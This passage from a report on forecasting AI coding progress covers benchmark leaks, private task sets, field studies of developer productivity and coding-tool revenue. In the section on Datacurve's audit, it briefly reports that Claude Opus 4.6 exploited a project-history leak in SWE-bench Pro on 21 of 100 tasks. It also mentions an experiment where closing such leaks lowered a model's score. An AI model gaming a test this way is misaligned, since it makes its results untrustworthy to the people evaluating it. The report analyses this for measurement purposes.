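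Public and commercial scores are comparable only when they come from similar runs. GPT-5 now has 41.8% on the public leaderboard, from a later run with different settings, while the commercial leaderboard still lists its 2025 score of 14.9%. Subtracting one from the other gives a gap of 27 points, three times the gap in the original paper.

### Tasks with dates

LiveCodeBench records when each contest problem appeared, so a tester can score a model only on problems published after its training data ends. In 2024, LiveCodeBench reported that a DeepSeek model did much worse on problems that the site LeetCode published from September 2023 onwards, which suggested that the model had memorized earlier ones. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench apply the same idea to new issues in software projects.

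Testing a model only on tasks newer than its training data depends on knowing when that data ends, which usually means trusting the model's developer. It also doesn't stop the model from finding a recent fix online during the test.

A fair comparison of two models can use only problems published after both models' training data ends, which can leave few problems. If one model's data ends in March and the other's in September, only problems from October onwards are usable. At 30 suitable problems a month, a test at the end of December has 90, and two models scoring near 80% would have to differ by about 12 points to be told apart. Waiting longer would add problems, but by then there will be a newer model with a later cutoff.

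### Tasks written from scratch

The company Datacurve had people write both the tasks and the tests for DeepSWE, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. The tasks are set in real projects but require changes that nobody had made. One task is to extend the programming language ABS so that a user can take every second or third item from a list. The instructions are short, and a correct solution needs about 5.5 times as much code as one for SWE-bench Pro.

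Newly written tasks have no existing fix for a model to have memorized or to find in the project's later history. Task writers can also design the tests to accept any correct solution. But new tests can have new faults, such as the missing requirements in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, and the protection against memorization weakens once solutions circulate.

Datacurve also audited rival benchmarks in May 2026 and, according to Morph's guide to SWE-bench Pro, reported the project-history leak in that benchmark. Datacurve has a commercial reason to criticise competitors, but CAIS found the same leak independently. In March, a mini-SWE-agent user had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 exploited the leak on 21 of 100 tasks.

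By mid-2026, GPT-5.5 led DeepSWE with 70%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 58%, while Gemini 3 Flash had 5%, so the test clearly separates strong systems from weak ones. But with only 113 tasks, the 12-point lead is slightly smaller than the gap needed to tell two systems apart under the independence assumption. In September, Meta reported 75.4% for its Muse Spark 1.3 on a revised version, DeepSWE v1.1. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) notes that the public leaderboard did not yet include that result. A question about the best DeepSWE score would therefore need to specify the version and whether a company's own figure counts.

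### Tasks that can keep getting harder

Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI wanted a kind of task whose difficulty he could raise almost without limit while keeping the same setup. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, which METR helped to develop and fund, a model must rebuild an existing program from its documentation, some example tests and a copy that it can run but whose source code it can't see. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on each of hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, 34% of a program's tests are hidden from the model, so that it can't pass by storing the right output for each test instead of writing a working program.

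The original programs can range from about ten lines of code to the tens of millions in the Linux kernel. The first edition has 25 programs. Epoch AI published 22 and kept three private. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that, as of June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had solved 56%, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. All the models reliably rebuilt small programs such as `uuid`, but none could rebuild any of the largest.

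The all-or-nothing scoring hides some progress. Failed attempts typically pass at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI's main example of success is gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, which Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI guesses that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Yet the best rebuilds of gotree count as failures because they passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests.

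A forecaster also has to check which MirrorCode score a question refers to. Epoch AI's regular leaderboard leaves out the small programs and tests the other 15 in two programming languages, with three attempts at each. Each attempt can use up to 10 billion tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) and run for up to seven days. The June figures cover all 25 programs under different limits, and Epoch AI warns against comparing the two sets of scores. The leaderboard is also imprecise because it has so few programs. If a model's six attempts at a program tended to succeed or fail together, two systems scoring near 50% would have to differ by about 36 points for the gap to be distinguishable from chance, although comparing them program by program would lower that threshold.

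Raising the difficulty doesn't prevent memorization. The original programs in MirrorCode are open source, so models have probably seen much of their code in training. Epoch AI checked for this and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed on some they did seem to have memorized. It concludes that memorization didn't dominate the results but may have contributed. MirrorCode's tasks are also unusually well defined. Adamczewski notes that they specify exactly what the program has to do and let the model measure its own progress, which is rarely true of research.

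Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) also recommends avoiding a ceiling by asking systems for the best solution they can find. AlgoTune, for example, measures how much a model can speed up programs for numerical calculations. The score can keep rising after models pass the human result. However, once models have found the large improvements, a small further gain may take much more ability than an early one, so equal increases in score don't mean equal progress.

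### Does secrecy keep a benchmark informative?

The argument for private tasks has three premises: benchmarks stop being informative because their answers leak, secrecy prevents leaks, and owners can keep the tasks secret for as long as a forecaster needs.

Comparing SWE-bench Pro's public set with its private commercial set helps test whether leaks explain rising scores. From September 2025 to July 2026, the best public score in Scale AI's own runs rose 38 points, from 23.3% to 61.5%, and the best commercial score rose 34 points, from 17.8% to 51.5%. Scale AI changed the harness for both sets during that period. If leaks had caused most of the public gain, the commercial scores should have fallen much further behind. Most of the rise therefore seems to come from better models and a better harness, which would push scores on a private benchmark towards its ceiling too. At that rate, the best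 commercial score would pass 80% in about spring 2027.

Leaks may still greatly affect the scores that companies report themselves. The highest self-reported score that Morph lists for SWE-bench Pro is 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5, which has no commercial score for comparison. In Cursor's experiment, closing the leaks lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by 14 points, which suggests how large the effect can be.

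Keeping a task set private doesn't always keep its answers out of training data. SWE-bench Pro's held-out tasks are private, but they come from public projects, so a model may have trained on the original fixes without anyone knowing they were answers to a test. Only the benchmark's commercial set uses private code.

Testing a model that runs on its developer's servers also exposes the test, because the tester has to send the instructions and parts of the codebase there. The developer doesn't receive the official fix or the hidden tests, but it could keep the task and have its engineers solve it. Contracts can forbid this, though outsiders can't easily verify that a company complied. Because of this risk, Deng and colleagues restricted their detailed analysis, in which GPT-5 classified other models' failures, to the public set.

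Secrecy also doesn't prevent training on similar tasks. Cognition, which makes coding agents, says in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that it checked that its training tasks shared no projects with SWE-bench Pro. This precaution is useful, but a model can still become very good at tasks in the same format. Developers can't make this check against the held-out set because they don't know which projects to avoid.

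The third premise weakens each time the tasks are used. The commercial leaderboard lists 14 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If Scale AI ran them through the developers' own services, those four companies have received the tasks. Private code can also become public if a startup releases it, and a task set's owner may share tasks deliberately, as Epoch AI did with most of FrontierMath.

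An owner can slow this process by holding some tasks back. Scale AI could leave its 858 held-out tasks unused until a forecasting question closes, then run the newest model and several older ones on them in the same week. Comparing the scores would show how much of the newest model's result reflected progress. This would work only once, because running the tasks would send them to the developers' servers.

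### What secrecy costs a forecaster

When tasks are public, outsiders look for mistakes in them. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit in which one outsider judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguous instructions or overly narrow tests. According to Morph, another user reported that a 60-second limit in the grading software could fail a correct solution if the project's tests ran slowly. Nobody outside Scale AI can look for such errors in the commercial set. If its tasks are faulty at the same rate as the public ones, the highest achievable score may be near 75%, and a forecast of 90% would be too high however capable AI became.

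Outsiders also can't check whether the owner of a private task set was fair. Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leads both of Scale AI's leaderboards. There is no evidence of favouritism. Others can test the model's first place on the public tasks, but they have to trust Scale AI's report of its first place on the commercial tasks.

Finally, the owner of a private test can stop running it. By late September 2026, neither SWE-bench Pro leaderboard had changed since 9 July, and neither included Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. Scale Labs, Scale AI's leaderboard site, lists results for all three on other coding tests, so access to the models wasn't the problem. A question about the best commercial score that closed that month would have resolved at 51.5%, whatever the newer models could do. If the benchmark had been public, someone else could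 have tested those models. A question based on private tasks therefore needs either a commitment from the owner to test particular models by a particular date, or a rule for what happens if the owner doesn't.

### Comparing renewed editions

The usual remedy for drift between editions is to repeat some tasks in both. Scores on the repeated tasks show how much the models have changed, and the difference between those scores and scores on the new tasks shows how much the test has changed.

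Suppose a benchmark has 300 tasks. The second edition keeps 100 as a core and replaces the other 200:

| Model and edition | Core tasks | Other tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, first edition | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| New model, second edition | 80% | 65% | 70% |

The new model leads the old one by 10 points on the totals but by 20 on the core. The new tasks seem harder, and we can estimate what the old model would have scored on them. The new model's odds of success are 4 to 1 on the core (80/20) and about 1.86 to 1 on the new tasks (65/35), lower by a factor of 2.15. If the old model's odds fall by the same factor, they go from 1.5 to about 0.7, a success rate of 41%. Its total on the second edition would then be about 47%, which is the fair figure to compare with the new model's 70%.

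This calculation assumes that the core tasks haven't leaked. They have been in use longest, so they are the most likely to have leaked, and a leak would produce the same table. The new model would do better on the core because it had seen the answers, even if the new tasks were no harder. Running the old model on the 200 new tasks distinguishes the two cases. A score near 41% means that the new tasks are harder, but if it scores about 60%, they are as easy as the old ones and the true progress is closer to 5 points.

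Old models aren't always available for such a check (OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 from Codex in August 2026), so it is best to run them as soon as the new edition is ready. The core must also be large enough to tell models apart.

Scale AI released a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro in September 2026 that left 251 of the original 731 tasks unchanged, and these could serve as a core. Reporting separate scores on them would connect the old results to the new ones, although only differences of about 7 points or more would be detectable when scores are near 80%. If someone ran the same models with the same harness on both versions, these scores would also help show how much of any change came from closing the leaks in the test environment.

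## Pairing a benchmark with evidence from real software work

Even a benchmark that is private, sound and hard to game may not show whether anyone would accept, release or use the code. Field measures, such as code merged, time saved and software released, come from real work and are closer to those outcomes. But they can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a company hiring more engineers. A paired design is a question, or a set of questions, that covers both a benchmark and a field measure. The two have different faults, so each can be used to check the other, and a gap between them is informative.

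### Four possible outcomes

A forecaster could pair the best score on SWE-bench Pro's private commercial set with the number of pull requests that public GitHub projects merge each month, and set a threshold for each measure.

If both measures pass their thresholds, the simplest explanation is that models have improved and engineers are benefiting. A false alarm would need two separate causes, because leaked answers can't raise the number of merges and hiring can't raise the benchmark score. Two such causes can still coincide, for example if the tasks leak in the same year that employers start rewarding people for opening more pull requests.

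If benchmark scores rise but measures of real work don't, someone may have gamed the benchmark. The models may also have improved without much effect on real work yet, because companies haven't adopted them or because the extra code is waiting for review. Rerunning the benchmark with any leaks closed would test for gaming, and counting the pull requests awaiting review would test for a backlog.

If the field measure rises but the benchmark score does not, the benchmark may have reached its ceiling, engineers may have learned to get more out of the models they already had, or they may be splitting the same work into smaller pull requests. The last explanation is more likely if the average pull request is shrinking.

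If neither measure rises, progress may have stalled, but a saturated benchmark combined with a shortage of reviewers would produce the same result. The forecaster can check whether the benchmark still had room to rise and whether people were writing more code.

### Would maintainers merge the code?

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares test results with human judgement of the same code. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The AI-written PRs covered 95 tasks and came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers weren't told who or what had written each PR. They said whether they would merge it and, if not, why.

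The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged at the time, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its attempts accepted gets an adjusted score of 34/68, or 50%. The models' test scores were on average 24 points higher than their adjusted scores from the maintainers. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass the tests, even after the adjustment.

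Maintainers rejected some solutions because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others because they worked but ignored the project's standards. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers judged its solutions only slightly better. Where the older model's solutions had failed the tests, many of Opus 4's failed only on code quality.

METR's error bars understate the uncertainty in the size of the gap because they leave out the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate for human fixes. That rate is based on 47 fixes, so its 95% confidence interval is about 55% to 81%, and a model with a raw score of 34% could have an adjusted score from 42% to 62%. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers are as likely to turn down a good AI fix as a good human one.

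The gap may also be growing, which would be link drift. METR estimates that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Counting only the best models of their time, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On one of the three projects, scikit-learn, the gap seems to have narrowed. This is weak evidence of drift in either direction.

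METR doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing code that maintainers would accept. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a pull request after review. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the comparison easier for the models.

### METR's trials with and without AI

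A randomized trial measures the effect of AI on work more directly. In 2025, according to Willison, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects. The developers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to speed them up, according to Fortune, but tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, so the two measures together would have shown a respectable benchmark score but no benefit at work.

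That result applies to the AI tools available from February to June 2025. METR (2026) started a second round in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

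METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because of who took part and what they worked on. More developers refused to join because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common, although METR thinks the developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more.

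Holding tasks back from a trial can make AI's measured time savings too low. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours without AI, and AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest. Using AI on all ten cuts the total from 100 hours to 75, a saving of 25%. If the developer keeps three of the five helped tasks out of the trial, the remaining seven take 70 hours without AI and 60 with it, a saving of 14%. As AI gets better, people will want to hold back more tasks, so the bias grows along with the effect being measured.

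Some of this bias was also present in the first round. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant reports withholding important or daunting tasks from the study, as well as large open-ended ones where AI might have helped more. The true slowdown in early 2025 may therefore have been smaller than 19%.

METR has suggested several other designs. Giving all developers the same fixed tasks would stop them from choosing what to submit, but the tasks would be less like their own work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also stop them from choosing tasks, but even more people would probably refuse to take part.

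### A company that tried to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times the baseline.

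AI didn't necessarily cause all of that rise. To estimate its share, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to coworkers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that, at April 2026 usage levels, AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. A developer's output rose by about 12% on adoption, and the rest of the gain came as they used the tools more. Estimates of the average effect over all the months after adoption vary by method. The simplest method gives a rise of 42%, while two stricter ones give 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 95% level.

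A forecasting question about this company would therefore have had to specify either the raw count or the estimated effect of AI. The raw count had doubled by April 2026, but by the main estimate, AI accounted for less than half of that increase.

Since the company had made pull requests a target, He and colleagues also checked for gaming. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas splitting work into more pull requests would have made them smaller. The number of new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total number of pull requests. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make simple padding unlikely, but the researchers say the checks don't show how much the extra code was worth.

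The number of pull requests also doesn't reflect a change in how the company reviewed them. Total volume rose to 3.1 times the baseline, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes the company had to undo didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but that figure wouldn't capture slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain.

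A pull request merged in 2026 had therefore passed a different check from one merged in 2024. This drift in a field measure extends beyond one company. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests that people write with AI close without explicit review.

### From writing code to releasing it

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to measure output at several stages. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active person from a year earlier, because people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. They estimate that the three generations of tools together raised commits (saved bundles of related changes) by 180%, the number of projects a developer works on by 50%, and releases by 30%.

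Their results for the first two generations show how the gain shrinks. The first is autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, and the second is interactive agents, which edit files under the developer's supervision.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
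| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Comparing 180% for commits with 30% for releases is slightly unfair, because the commit figure includes autonomous agents, the third generation, and Demirer and colleagues report no separate effect of those agents on releases. For the first two generations alone, the figures are about 140% for commits and 30% for releases.

People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would make its effect look larger. The researchers tested for this with Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Commits were still 23% higher months after people adopted it, so busy periods could account for some of the AI effect but probably not most of it. The release estimates cover only developers who had released something shortly before adopting an AI tool. If those developers were unusually active, their gains would tend to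 be smaller, because the most active developers gain least from AI. But the researchers found the same decline from stage to stage when they estimated effects separately by level of activity.

Their explanation is that each stage combines the output of the stage before with other work, much of it still human. If output from the earlier stage rises by a factor A and the work added at the next stage stays the same, output there rises by the factor

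G = (θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage rise in output when input from the earlier stage rises by 1%, and σ measures how easily more of that input can make up for a lack of human work. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which gives ρ = −3.

As a toy example, suppose a team has three stages (writing, merging and releasing) and AI doubles the amount of code the team writes. Merged code rises by a factor of (0.75 × 2⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3), or 1.43, which is a 43% increase. Replacing the 2 in the formula with 1.43 gives a factor of 1.25 for releases, a 25% increase.

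As A grows, its term in the formula disappears, so even unlimited code would raise this team's merged code by at most 59% and its releases by at most 32%. To go further, the team also needs AI to help with review and release. The company that He and colleagues studied did this for review, handing much of it to machines. In Demirer and colleagues' data, agents increased the number of pull requests by far more than the formula predicts from lines of code alone, which suggests that agents already help at later stages.

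After software is released, its use depends on other people's time and interest. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large marketplaces but no rise in total use. Either many of the new apps aren't very good or people haven't found them yet, and the data can't distinguish the two. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for themselves.

### Why the findings can all be true

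These results concern different stages, so they can all be correct. METR's trials measured the time to finish a task, its maintainers judged whether code was fit to merge, and He and colleagues counted pull requests. Demirer and colleagues followed the work through to release and use. Heavy AI use can also coincide with a small rise in output. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the US and that this raised code contributions by 3.6%.

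The effect of AI also depends on the kind of code. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase wasn't statistically significant. METR's first trial involved experienced people working on projects they knew well, where AI may have had less to offer.

The studies disagree about why the gains grow over time. In the study by He and colleagues, developers' output rose with accumulated use, but the researchers couldn't separate practice from better models. When they tested a made-up model release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains of people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch levelled off for months and then jumped after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, which points to better models. If practice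 is the main cause, a field measure could keep rising for a while after models stop improving, and a forecaster could mistake that for progress in AI.

### Writing the pair into a question

Two separate questions are the easiest to write, and each is still useful if the other fails. But readers can't tell from the answers how a forecaster thinks the measures are connected. Suppose she gives the benchmark a 70% chance of passing its threshold and the field measure a 40% chance. Her probability that both pass could be anywhere from 10% to 40%. A figure of 40% would mean she thinks the field measure will pass only if the benchmark does, while 28% (0.7 × 0.4) would mean she thinks the two results are unrelated.

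Organisers can ask about that connection directly with a conditional question: if the benchmark passes, will the field measure pass too? Her answer would be 57% (0.4/0.7) in the first case and 40% in the second. However, organisers would normally annul the question if the benchmark missed its threshold, which she thinks has a 30% chance. A high answer also doesn't mean the benchmark gain would cause the field gain, since greater investment in AI could raise both.

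A joint question resolves yes only if both measures pass. This makes it hard to game, because the two measures are quite different. But a no could mean that only the benchmark passed, only the real-work measure passed, or neither did, and a forecaster would draw very different conclusions from each.

I would instead ask one question with an answer for each of the four outcomes. A forecaster might give 35% to both rising, 35% to the benchmark alone, 5% to the field measure alone and 25% to neither. These numbers imply 70% for the benchmark, 40% for the field measure, and 50% for the field measure if the benchmark passes. Organisers therefore get everything the other three forms would give them, and they don't have to annul the question when the benchmark falls short.

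The benchmark and the field measure may need different deadlines. The company in He and colleagues' study took ten months to reach its target, so if both measures end on the same date, they may show a rise only in the benchmark because work takes longer to change. Giving the field measure an extra year would allow for this, but would delay the result.

It is harder to make sure that the field measure will exist at all. Field studies are slow, and when METR published the maintainers' verdicts in March 2026, the newest model in the study was about six months old. They are also expensive, and researchers rarely repeat them in the same form. METR's second trial ran into the problems described above, and the company He and colleagues studied is anonymous, so outsiders can't see its data. The AI Futures Project's forecasters had very little data for grading their own predictions of uplift (how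 many times faster work goes with AI). "We really wish we had better estimates of uplift," one of them wrote. METR's first trial, which came out after they had published *AI 2027*, convinced them that their starting estimate had been too high.

A question can rely on a study only if someone has promised to repeat it by a given date. Otherwise, public counts are safer. Demirer and colleagues plotted one that anyone can look up, the monthly number of merged pull requests on public GitHub projects. The count grew roughly linearly from 2019 to 2024, then began to rise faster in early 2025. But agents can open pull requests in bulk, and projects can merge them with little review, so the question should also track releases. Releases are harder to inflate by accident, though a developer could still deliberately publish trivial ones.

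### FrontierCode: maintainers' standards inside a benchmark

A benchmark can judge code by the standard a field study would use, without waiting for the study. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a benchmark from Cognition. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the maintainer listed the faults that would stop them from merging a solution. A solution with any of these faults scores zero, and the rest are scored on further criteria, such as style and readability.

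The grading covers what ordinary hidden tests miss. It checks that a solution changes only what it needs to, and that any tests the model wrote fail on the original code, as they should if they detect the problem. A language model judges qualities such as readability. Another tool adapts the hidden tests to the names a solution uses, which avoids the naming failures seen in SWE-bench Verified.

When FrontierCode came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, with 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The same model had scored 73.0% on SWE-bench Pro in Cursor's closed environment. FrontierCode's higher standard may not be the only reason for the lower scores, since the tasks also differ, but the benchmark had more room left to measure progress.

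One of its published examples shows how hard it is to turn a maintainer's judgement into a rule. The task is to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is identical, but the solution fails because the lines could stop matching if someone later changed the function. A careful reviewer might well object, but the published instructions don't cover long warnings, so failing for this reason is much like failing an overly strict test.

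Maintainers also disagree with one another. METR's reviewers turned down about a third of the human fixes that their own projects had already accepted, so one maintainer's list of requirements may not match what the project would accept. A useful check would be to have other maintainers of the same projects review solutions that pass FrontierCode, without telling them where the solutions came from.

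Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks, but Cognition sells a coding agent and doesn't plan to publish the tasks, so outsiders can't easily confirm this. FrontierCode also stops at the decision to merge. The model can't respond to a reviewer, and the benchmark can't measure how long real pull requests wait or whether anyone uses the finished software. It would still be better to pair with a field measure than SWE-bench Pro would, because code quality would explain less of any gap between the benchmark and the field measure.

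## Revenue and adoption of coding tools

Revenue shows whether people will pay for a coding tool's work, which benchmark scores and counts of merged code don't measure. This is one reason it attracts forecasters. A company that pays for a coding tool has reason to ask whether it is worth the price, and a model can't raise its developer's revenue by memorizing answers. Revenue also has plenty of room to grow. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. World economic output last year was $118 trillion, according to a World Bank figure cited in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Spending on coding tools will stop growing well before it reaches that total, but no fixed set of tasks limits it.

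Buyers don't always judge value carefully. Willison (2026) repeats a story from the news site Axios in which an anonymous consultant says a client spent half a billion dollars in one month because it had set no usage limits on its employees' Claude licences.

### Three meanings of revenue

Booked revenue is what a company records in its accounts for a period, normally as it delivers the service. Run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year, usually the latest month times twelve. Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of subscriptions and contracts that a company expects to continue.

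Suppose a coding tool has 1,000 subscribers who pay $20 a month, and in October one company also spends $30,000 on extra use. Booked revenue for October is $50,000, and the run rate is $600,000. If only the subscriptions count as recurring, annual recurring revenue is $240,000. People use ARR for both annual figures, so anyone writing a question about ARR has to specify which one. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* adds that some companies calculate a run rate from recent bookings, the value of newly signed contracts, which can differ from booked revenue.

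"Recurring" does not describe most of Anthropic's revenue well. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), the company expects usage-based charges to remain the substantial majority of its revenue. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*, point out that many of its customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time. A run rate assumes that the latest month's spending will continue. The client's half-billion-dollar bill would add $6 billion to a run rate, as Willison notes, but only half a billion to the revenue in the accounts. The $6 billion is about 13% of the $47 billion run rate that Anthropic had just announced.

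When revenue grows quickly, the run rate at the end of a year is also far above the revenue booked during it, because the early months were much smaller. If revenue grows by the same percentage every month, and g-fold over the year, the year's booked revenue B and the December run rate R have this ratio:

B/R = (1 − 1/g) / (12 × (1 − g^(−1/12)))

If a company grows 20% in a year, its booked revenue for that year is 92% of its year-end run rate. The share falls to 64% if revenue triples and 43% if it grows tenfold. Anthropic booked $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), and ended the year with a run rate of about $9 billion. A question about whether its 2025 revenue would pass $8 billion would have resolved no using booked revenue and yes using the run rate.

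### Figures for coding products

Companies seldom publish revenue for coding alone. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its coding agent, Claude Code, had annualised run-rate revenue of over $2.5 billion, more than twice the figure at the start of the year. Claude Code had reached $1 billion the previous November, the same month the maker of Cursor announced that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. OpenAI includes Codex in its ChatGPT subscriptions, so anyone estimating Codex's revenue has to decide how much of each subscription to credit to coding.

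Claude Code's revenue figure also leaves out what Anthropic earns when other companies build its models into their own coding tools. Anthropic's total revenue includes that money, but also revenue from office work, research and every other use of Claude. In February, Claude Code made up about 18% of Anthropic's $14 billion run rate. If Claude Code's share in October was between 10% and 40%, its run rate was between $8 billion and $32 billion. The company total is therefore a poor substitute for a coding figure, but it is the only series with many recent values.

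It also became much easier to check on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. An amendment a week later added the third quarter, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The table compares these accounts with the run rates Anthropic announced, except for the July run rate, which comes from a single unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). The booked figure for late 2025 is the year's total minus the first three quarters.

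| Quarter | Booked revenue | Booked revenue × 4 | Run rates for the whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | $8 billion | About $9 billion at the end of December |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | $19 billion | $14 billion on 12 February, over $30 billion by 6 April |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | $46 billion | Over $47 billion in May |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $68 billion | Over $65 billion at the end of July, about $71 billion on 30 September |

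Four times a quarter's revenue is the average run rate during that quarter, so if the company is growing, it should fall between the run rates at the start and end of the quarter. The announced run rates fit this pattern throughout 2026, as does the leaked July figure. According to Willison, the writer Ed Zitron had been extremely sceptical of the $30 billion figure. Willison replied that lying to investors would be securities fraud and that the real numbers would come out in the prospectus. The prospectus has since been published, and its figures support the run rates. The quarterly figures for 2026 are unaudited, so small corrections are still possible.

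If Anthropic lists its shares, it will have to publish its accounts every quarter. Booked revenue from those reports would be a better basis for a forecasting question than run rates, which the company has mostly announced when it had good news about funding or a partnership. A question about coding revenue could use the reports only if Anthropic reported Claude Code separately.

### Price times use

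Revenue is the average price multiplied by the amount of use. If the price falls by 40% and use triples, revenue rises to 1.8 times its earlier level (0.6 × 3). A forecaster who saw only the 80% rise in revenue could not tell whether this had happened or the price had risen by 80% with no change in use. After a 40% price cut, use must grow by two-thirds to keep revenue level.

Many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Revenue from these customers depends on how many tokens each task takes as well as the number of tasks. At the same price per token, Anthropic earns half as much from a bug fix if a better model needs half as many tokens, and it can earn more if a worse model needs several attempts. Individual subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so they can use a tool much more without adding to revenue.

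Competition can make revenue fall while AI systems improve. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched Claude Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified at about 8% of the cost. If every customer using Opus 5 to fix such bugs switched to DeepSeek, spending on the same work would fall by about 92%. Forecasters who want to know how much work AI does should therefore look for token or task counts alongside revenue. Measuring how good the models are requires different indicators.

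### Other reasons revenue and ability diverge

A company that sells below cost can grow quickly even if its customers don't value the tool highly. Anthropic's computing costs were 201% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% a year later, according to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company took in $2.08 for each dollar of computing costs in the second quarter of 2026, up from less than a dollar in late 2025. Subsidy is therefore a much weaker explanation for the growth in 2026 than for the growth in early 2025. These figures don't rule it out, because they are averages for the whole company, and a fixed-price subscription can still lose money on a developer who runs agents all day.

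Some customers may buy Claude's answers to train their own models rather than to use as finished work. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and Mint thinks these are likely to include other AI companies that train on Claude's answers. That share of the $33.2 billion Anthropic booked in the first nine months would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

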